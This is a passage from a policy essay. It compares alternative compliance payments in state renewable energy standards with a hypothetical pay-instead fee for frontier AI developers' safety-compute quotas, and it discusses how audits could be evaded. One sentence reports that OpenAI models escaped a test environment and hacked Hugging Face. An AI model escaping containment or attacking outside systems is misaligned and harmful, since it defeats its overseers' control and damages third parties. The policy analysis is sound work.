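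Owners of wind and solar farms lose income when the requirement falls, as they do when a fee cut lowers the price. In *Opposition to Freezing the Class I RPS at 35%* (2025), two trade groups, the American Clean Power Association and MAREC Action, argued that the freeze added risk just as developers were hurrying to secure expiring federal tax incentives, and that investors would now doubt other states' targets too. They also objected that the Board had cancelled a proceeding in which they could have discussed the freeze. Their members profit from higher credit prices, but their complaint about notice is the same one Massachusetts legislators made about the fee.

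Connecticut cut its Class I requirement from 30% in 2025 to 25% in 2026, and the requirement will then rise to 29% by 2030 (State of Connecticut, *Renewable Portfolio Standards Overview*). The law that lowered the requirement also orders the state to procure new zero-carbon renewable power for 7% of its electricity use, on top of the requirement (summary by the Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). The state can therefore still support new plants while customers buy fewer credits at close to $40 each.

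### Long-term contracts and fixed payments

In the year when Delmarva paid the fee in place of 518,970 main-tier credits in Delaware, it paid no fees in the solar tier. SRECTrade, a broker of solar credits, describes a programme in which Delmarva buys these credits through competitive bidding on 20-year contracts, starting with a pilot in 2012. The contracts probably helped, but the solar fee was also $150, six times the main-tier fee, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

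A long-term contract protects a project from later changes in the fee, because the buyer has agreed to a price for the whole term. The risk shifts to customers. If a utility signs for $35 and the market drops to $25, its customers pay $10 more per credit than the market price. Barbose finds that long-term contracts make compliance costs vary less from year to year. Distribution utilities are better placed to sign them than competitive retailers, which may lose their customers long before a contract ends.

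Massachusetts proposed contracts for Clean Peak credits in January 2021. JD Supra (2021), a legal news site, reports that distribution utilities would have asked for bids twice a year, so that battery projects could be sure enough of their income to get loans. The shortage in 2023 suggests that the proposal had brought in little supply by then.

New Jersey has gone further with solar and replaced the credit market for new projects with fixed payments. Owners of newer systems get a payment for each MWh for 15 years and can sell their certificates only to the distribution utilities, which buy all of them. After each year ends, the state divides the certificates among suppliers according to their sales and subtracts them from the main-tier requirement.

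| New Jersey solar programme, 2024 | How the price is set | Average price | Certificates retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original credit market | Trading, with a $218 fee | $206.98 | 3,156,170 |
| Transition programme | Regulator | $135.24 | 958,816 |
| Current programme | Regulator for some projects, bidding for others | $92.03 | 341,632 |

In the original market, suppliers also paid $73 million in fees for 334,948 missing credits. The newer programmes have no such shortfall and need no alternative compliance payment, because suppliers owe exactly as many certificates as solar owners produce. But the state no longer controls the quantity, and if it sets the payment to solar owners too low, few people will build solar panels.

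The lower prices don't prove that fixed payments are cheaper, because the newer systems may have cost less to build and different kinds of project qualify for each programme. But an owner with a guaranteed payment doesn't need an extra return to cover the risk of a price collapse. Replacing the market takes time because the state has to honour its promises to earlier owners. The original market still accounted for more than half of New Jersey's $1.4 billion in compliance spending in 2024. The fee in that market is due to fall from $208 in 2025 to $128 in 2033.

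### Choosing a response

The regulator can use the causes identified in the compliance record to choose among these options, in this order:

1. If credits sold well below the fee just before the deadline, leave the fee alone. The payments probably came from suppliers that bought too late or needed very few credits. If bills are the problem, slow the requirement.
2. If the state miscalculated the obligation, correct the calculation and leave the fee alone.
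3. If other states' suppliers outbid the state's own, raise the fee above the price at which the region's credits run out. If customers can't afford that, lower the requirement, because a small increase that stays below the regional price brings in more payments and no more credits.
4. If the region has too few credits but enough projects are under construction, wait. A temporary freeze with a published end date can limit payments in the meantime.
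5. If the region has too few credits and developers aren't building, compare the fee with the gap of the most expensive project needed. If the fee is below the gap, raise it or offer contracts that cover the gap. If it is already above the gap, offer contracts or fix whatever is delaying permits and grid connections.

A state can correct a calculation for the next compliance year, but it should announce changes to the fee well ahead. The Delaware Administrative Code offers a useful precedent for requirements: the commission must adopt the percentages for 2036 and later years at least two years in advance. Connecticut gave slightly more notice of its fee cut. Two to three years is enough for many retail contracts to expire and for developers to change their plans, though the owners of projects already built still bear the loss. To protect those projects too, a state can apply the lower fee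 only to newer plants, in a separate tier, or give the older plants contracts before it cuts the fee.

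## Setting a pay-instead fee on AI safety obligations

A state can charge electricity suppliers for missing credits because its law sets how many each supplier owes, but no US law specifies how much safety work an AI developer must do. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have proposed a fee that a developer could pay instead of doing that work. Anyone designing one would have to infer its effects from states' experience with electricity suppliers and from the little that developers publish about their costs.

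### What developers owe now

Several people have asked frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, to reserve a fixed share of their resources for safety. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A year earlier, OpenAI had pledged 20% of the compute (computing power) it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems smarter than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both as forerunners of today's proposals. OpenAI disbanded the team doing that work in May 2024, and there seems to be no public account of how much of the compute the team received. The pledge set a quantity, but outsiders had no way to check it and OpenAI faced no set consequence for falling short.

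The most detailed proposal for a compulsory share is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It suggests that, after a pilot at 5 to 20%, developers spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. A developer could also meet the requirement by donating the compute to outside safety nonprofits. This option is the closest existing idea to an alternative compliance payment, though the developer would give up computing time instead of money. The group lists taxes and subsidies among other possible tools but doesn't develop them.

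*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a pseudonymous forum post (ptd, 2026), asks for less. Developers would have to devote 25% of their compute to safety only once models reached 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, and the share would rise from there. According to the post, the strongest public model scores 169.

Other proposals use prices for different purposes. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Developers would owe that tax no matter how much safety work they did. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for the compute that developers use to run models for customers, to make AI more efficient and cut its emissions.

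Existing laws mostly require disclosure. Three states have passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share core requirements, according to OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*. These laws make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't set a quota of safety work. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies are policing themselves, the Associated Press reported. A company that ignored the accord would break no law, so it would have no legal obligation that a fee could replace.

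Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks and let outside evaluators review them regularly. The government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bill doesn't include a pay-instead fee, but legislators could attach one to its duties.

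### The unit and the person who checks it

The law first has to specify who owes the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules should be triggered by a company's spending on AI research or compute instead of by the features of a particular model. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company-wide test like this suits a quota of general safety work better than a test for each model, because a company can move people and chips between models.

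Researcher time is the easiest unit to explain, but its value changes quickly. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, and that its average engineer now contributes 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. At 2,000 working hours a year, $6.6 million is $3,300 an hour, far more than a fee based on a researcher's salary would be. Developers could also fill much of the quota by changing job titles.

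Completed evaluations are closer to what the public wants, but an evaluation can take anywhere from an afternoon to several months. A regulator would have to specify which tests count and what a competent test involves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposals, finds that policymakers still have to create most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions that such a system needs.

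Chip-hours, meaning one AI chip running for one hour, are the easiest to meter. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a developer could account for them:

1. The developer logs every computing job with its owner, the type of chip, the time and the data or code used.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit.
3. Software and staff sort the jobs into those that improve the capabilities of AI and those that don't.
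4. The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

Step 3 is the hard one. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't precisely define capability work, and they count any job with some capability benefit as capability work even if it also helps safety. They argue that their basic method would not withstand deliberate evasion, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the whole obligation in a 5% pilot. The error would matter less for a cap on capability research, which is the use they have in mind. Larsen and Dean (2026), a blog version of the proposal, estimates that a cap of 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year.

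The auditor also has to know how many chips the developer has. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that developers could evade almost any rule by using chips the auditors can't see. With a quota of 25% of compute, each hidden chip-hour would also cut the obligation by a quarter of a chip-hour.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of the sorting by requiring developers to publish the code and results of any work that counts towards the quota. A developer that used those hours to improve its products would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But developers might then keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less informative about the systems that matter most. The group therefore proposes some exceptions and a starting share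 of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if developers used all of it for capability work.

### A fee that looks generous and fails

A hypothetical developer owes 1 million chip-hours of safety work. Renting a chip-hour costs $2, and the developer earns $6 from each one it uses for its products. The state sets the fee at $3 for each missing chip-hour, 50% more than the rent.

| | Does the safety work | Pays the fee |
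|---|---|---|
| Product revenue from these chip-hours | none | $6 million |
| Rent | $2 million | $2 million |
| Fee | none | $3 million |
| Result | loss of $2 million | gain of $1 million |

Paying the fee leaves the developer $3 million better off than complying. The rent doesn't affect the choice, because the developer owes it either way. The developer would pay any fee below $6.

The rental price is the wrong benchmark because a developer that can rent a chip-hour for $2 and earn $6 from it will already have rented all it can get. If it could easily rent another million chip-hours, it could do the safety work for $2 million, keep all its customers, and avoid a $3 million fee. Anthropic describes a shortage of this kind in its share prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company says that customers want more than its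 compute can supply. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more for chips at short notice.

Safety work can also benefit the developer, for example by making a model easier to sell to banks. If an hour of this work is worth $1 to the developer, the fee has to exceed $5 instead of $6. A duty to publish the results may reduce that benefit and so raise the fee the state needs.

Judging by Anthropic's accounts, $6 does not seem too high. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of that compute. At that rate, a $2 chip-hour would bring in nearly $14. This average overstates what one more chip-hour would bring in, because the revenue also depends on past research and on marketing.

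At least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending goes to training, research and internal use. A developer that puts so much compute into research while customers are waiting presumably thinks an hour of compute spent on research is worth at least as much as an hour sold to customers. That value doesn't appear in any accounts, because it depends on products that don't exist yet. An electricity regulator can compare its fee with the price of a renewable energy credit, but an AI regulator would have to guess what a developer expects to gain from being a few weeks ahead of a rival.

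### How growth erodes the fee

Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, a fivefold increase in five quarters. If the invented developer's $6 grew at that pace, it would reach about $31 over the same period. A $7 fee, high enough at first to make the developer do the work, would be too low after about six weeks, and a $12 fee after about six months. Indexing the fee to consumer prices would make almost no difference over such a short time.

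A regulator could instead tie the fee to the developer's revenue per chip-hour, but that figure is always out of date. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while compute costs were 300% higher. Revenue per compute dollar therefore rose to about 3.7 times its level a year earlier. At that rate, a fee based on last year's figure would have to be nearly four times as high to change the developer's choice.

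Growth may also slow or reverse. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* gives the company's quarterly revenue in 2026 as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, so quarterly growth fell from 147% to 45%. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay for its chips even if its customers leave. Idle chips earn nothing, so a developer would rather use them for safety work than pay even a $1 fee. A fixed fee would therefore produce the most safety work during a slump and the least during a boom, when developers are probably releasing new systems fastest.

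The AI Futures Project's option of donating compute avoids the need to forecast revenue, because a donated chip-hour costs the developer whatever that hour could have earned, whether $6 this year or $31 later. The rules would need to convert hours on old chips to a common standard and stop developers from donating only when demand is low.

### Fees in several states and for several duties

States compete for renewable credits because each credit counts only once. Safety research works differently because one piece of work can satisfy several states.

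Fees that are too low on their own can together be high enough to make a developer do safety work, if the states charging them accept the same work. Suppose three states each require 1 million chip-hours of safety work and charge $2.50 for each missing hour, and a chip-hour would earn the developer $6 elsewhere. If all three states accept the same work, each hour saves the developer $7.50 in fees, so it does the work. If each state requires separate work, an hour saves only $2.50, so the developer pays all three fees instead.

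Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress replaced the three invented fees with a single national fee of $2.50, the developer would stop doing the work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A state therefore can't count on its neighbours' fees lasting.

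Outside evaluators are more like credits, because each can take on only so many clients. If California and New York each required a separate review, and California charged more for missing one, developers would book the available evaluators for California first. New York would collect fees instead, much as Maryland did when suppliers in neighbouring states outbid its own for credits.

Two duties within one state can also compete for a developer's chips. Suppose the fee is $7 per chip-hour for missed safety research and $5 for missed monitoring of models in use. If a chip-hour earns $6 in product revenue, the developer does the research and pays the fee instead of monitoring. To get both, the state has to set each fee above what the developer gives up by complying, which may mean different dollar amounts for different kinds of work.

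### Who gets the money

In the invented example, the fee raises $3 million, which rents 1.5 million chip-hours at $2 each. That is 50% more compute than the developer withheld. Electricity funds usually can't replace the whole shortfall, because suppliers tend to pay the fee when credits cost more than the fee. An AI developer pays because its own use of the chips is so profitable, and the rental price can be well below the fee. This works only if the fund can find chips to rent at $2, which would be difficult during a shortage.

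There is also an economic argument for independent research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because it has high fixed costs and other companies benefit from the results without paying. Governments fund basic science for the same reason. A fund could pay for tests that every developer can use, or for research that a developer would not want done.

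But outside researchers can't do all of the missing work. They can study public models and build tests, but they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. The AI Futures Project mentions that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had employee-level access at Anthropic. If access is voluntary, a developer could pay its fee and then keep out the researchers the fee supports, so a developer that pays should still have to give approved researchers access.

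The fund might also collect more than it could spend. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. A 5% safety quota would come to $448 million, and a fee of one and a half times the cost would raise up to $671 million in six months. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, at about $5 million and $15 million. Groups of that size could not make good use of hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. A large unspent balance would tempt legislators, as Maryland's energy fund did.

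Evaluators that depend on the fees would lose income whenever developers did more of their own safety work, so their basic budget should come from somewhere else. Developers could instead pay evaluators directly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would allow this as long as the payment doesn't affect the evaluators' independence, but a registered evaluator that wants to be hired again may find it hard to stay independent. A levy on all developers, with the regulator choosing the evaluators, would avoid both problems.

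Some of the money could go back to companies as a subsidy. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for AI security research, available to companies that spend more than in the previous year and publish their findings. The credit is worth 50 cents on a $2 chip-hour. With the credit and the avoided $3 fee, the hypothetical developer would gain $3.50 by doing the work, which is still less than the $6 it would give up.

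### A limit on payment and a public record

A state could limit the share of their obligation that developers can meet by paying the fee. With a limit of 20%, the hypothetical developer has to do 800,000 hours of safety work and can pay the fee on the other 200,000. It gives up $4.8 million in revenue and pays $600,000 in fees, for a total of $5.4 million, compared with $3 million if it could pay the fee on the whole obligation.

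The limit works only if exceeding it costs more than complying. If the fine for each further missing hour is $5, the developer will pay it, and the fine becomes a second fee. The state needs a fine well above $6 or a nonfinancial sanction, such as a ban on training larger models until the developer catches up. It would have to draft that sanction separately, because the power to halt models in Anthropic's draft bill covers only imminent and very serious harm.

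Regulators should also publish what each developer did separately from what it paid. Massachusetts counts payments as compliance, and under that convention a report on AI safety could show 100% compliance even if no developer did any safety work that year. For the hypothetical developer under the 20% limit, the record should list 1 million hours owed, 800,000 done, and 200,000 paid for.

Dean and Larsen would add an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the developer did not count as capability research. Outside researchers could then judge whether the developer had classified those projects correctly. Dean and Larsen also want developers to publish in documents where false statements are punishable, starting with the safety frameworks that California requires and later moving to financial reports.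 Publicity probably affects a few famous companies more than dozens of electricity retailers, although developers can also learn from it how little their rivals are doing.

### A trigger for raising the fee

Delaware's trigger freezes the renewable requirement when suppliers pay the fee too often. For safety work, it would make more sense for a state to raise the fee. The timing of the increase matters a great deal when revenue grows quickly. The invented developer illustrates this if its $6 grows at Anthropic's recent pace and the state starts with a $3 fee. One version of the trigger doubles the fee after two consecutive quarters of payments, and the other doubles it after one.

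| Quarter | A chip-hour earns | Fee, two-quarter trigger | Developer's choice | Fee, one-quarter trigger | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $3 | pays | $3 | pays |
| 2 | $8.30 | $3 | pays | $6 | pays |
| 3 | $11.60 | $6 | pays | $12 | does the work |
| 4 | $16.10 | $6 | pays | $12 | pays |
| 5 | $22.40 | $12 | pays | $24 | does the work |
| 6 | $31.20 | $12 | pays | $24 | pays |

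Under the slower trigger, the fee never catches up with the developer's revenue per chip-hour. Under the faster one, the developer does the required work in only two of the six quarters, even though the fee rises eightfold. A better trigger would reset the fee to, say, twice the developer's latest revenue per chip-hour as soon as payments passed 10% of the obligation. With that revenue growing 39% a quarter, the state would have to reset the fee again after about two quarters.

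Fast changes would do less harm in AI than in electricity. A wind farm's owners borrow for decades against an expected credit price and can't move the turbines. Anthropic describes its compute as a single shared resource for all its work, so a developer can shift chips from products to safety within weeks. Customers might have to wait longer for service as a result.

### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

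Chip-hours are as uniform as renewable credits, but a credit measures electricity produced, while a chip-hour measures only an input to safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. A 1% shortfall in chip-hours could mean losing a duplicate experiment or the one that would have found a serious flaw.

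Delay also matters more for safety work than for renewable energy. A wind farm that opens two years late still provides most of its benefit, but safety work protects only the systems that come after it. In Gan's model of how a developer should divide its compute, customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during a period of very fast AI progress, and the developer uses the freed compute for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58% if the safety share stays constant, and to 51% if most of the work comes early. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and the other figures depend on it, so only the direction deserves much weight. A fund that collects fees this year and awards grants next year would deliver its research late, when it protects less.

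Some safety controls can't be delayed. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a developer pays into a research fund instead of using the controls that would prevent such an escape, the payment will not reverse it.

The number of companies also matters. Massachusetts had 24 suppliers in 2007, while the AI Futures Project assumes three frontier companies in its example. With so few, there would hardly be a market in safety credits, and so no price to compare with the fee. If one developer paid instead of doing the work, the country's safety work could fall by a third. Each company would also have a strong reason to lobby over the exact fee. Even if developers could trade credits, safety work on one company's model doesn't necessarily make a rival's model safer.

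The original reason for the alternative compliance payment is also weaker for chip-hours. An electricity supplier depends on other companies for credits, but a developer that owes a share of its own compute always has the chips to comply, so it can't face a shortage or a trader who has cornered the supply. Outside evaluations are different, because evaluators are scarce and a developer that needs a review before a deadline has little bargaining power. A price ceiling would protect the developer, but the reviews it could then skip may be the safety work that the public most needs.

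### Which duties could carry a fee

A price suits obligations where each unit of shortfall does about the same harm, while a fixed requirement suits those where harm rises steeply once there is a shortfall. Gan applies that distinction to AI. A rule that fixes the share of compute going to safety research makes development dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, because nobody knows how productive the research will be. A ceiling on the risk leaves the dates uncertain instead. A pay-instead fee would leave both the dates and the risk uncertain and cap only what a developer has to spend.

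| Duty | Could it carry a fee? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute for general safety research | Yes, for a small part | No single hour is critical, and outsiders can do some of the work |
| Contributions to shared tests and data | Yes | A fund can pay others to produce them |
| Regular outside review | Only when no evaluator is free, with a new date | A late review is still useful, but a skipped one is not |
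| Testing a model before release | No | One missed test can leave a dangerous ability undetected |
| Security and containment | No | A single failure can be irreversible |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | No | They cost little, and money can't replace the information |

A fee based on the cost of compliance could be far too low to get developers to do pre-release testing. Astral Codex Ten guessed that a large developer might spend $25 million to replicate METR's and Apollo's work, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model. Suppose a developer's revenue is $16.8 billion a quarter, as Anthropic's was in the third quarter of 2026, and a new model would raise it by 10%. Each week of delay would then cost the developer about $129 million in revenue. If testing would delay the release by a week, the developer would rather pay a $25 million fee, or even a $100 million one,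 to skip it.

For the most serious harms, no fee would be large enough, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A proposal published in Lawfare would have frontier companies share liability for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could pay. This would give each company a reason to watch the others, which a fee doesn't.

The case for a fee is stronger for general research. Developers would know their maximum cost in advance. A 5% quota with a fee of one and a half times the cost of compute would have cost Anthropic at most $671 million in the first half of 2026, or about 4% of its revenue. Legislators who fear that a quota will cripple an American company might accept one with a capped cost. The fee would also fund research that developers don't control, and the public would learn which companies had chosen to pay it.

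A fee might also lead to fewer waivers. If a quota has no lawful alternative and the largest developer falls short, the regulator has to punish it or excuse it. Few regulators would want to halt a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue because it missed a research-hours quota, so they would probably excuse it, and other developers would ask for the same treatment. With a fee, the regulator can bill the developer for the shortfall without having to negotiate.

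These advantages depend on a fee high enough that developers usually do the work, and the invented $3 fee is too low. A regulator starting with a 5% pilot could let developers meet up to a fifth of it by donating chip-hours instead of paying dollars. The regulator would not need to estimate what a chip-hour earns, and it could use the pilot to test how well auditors can recognise safety research before raising the quota.
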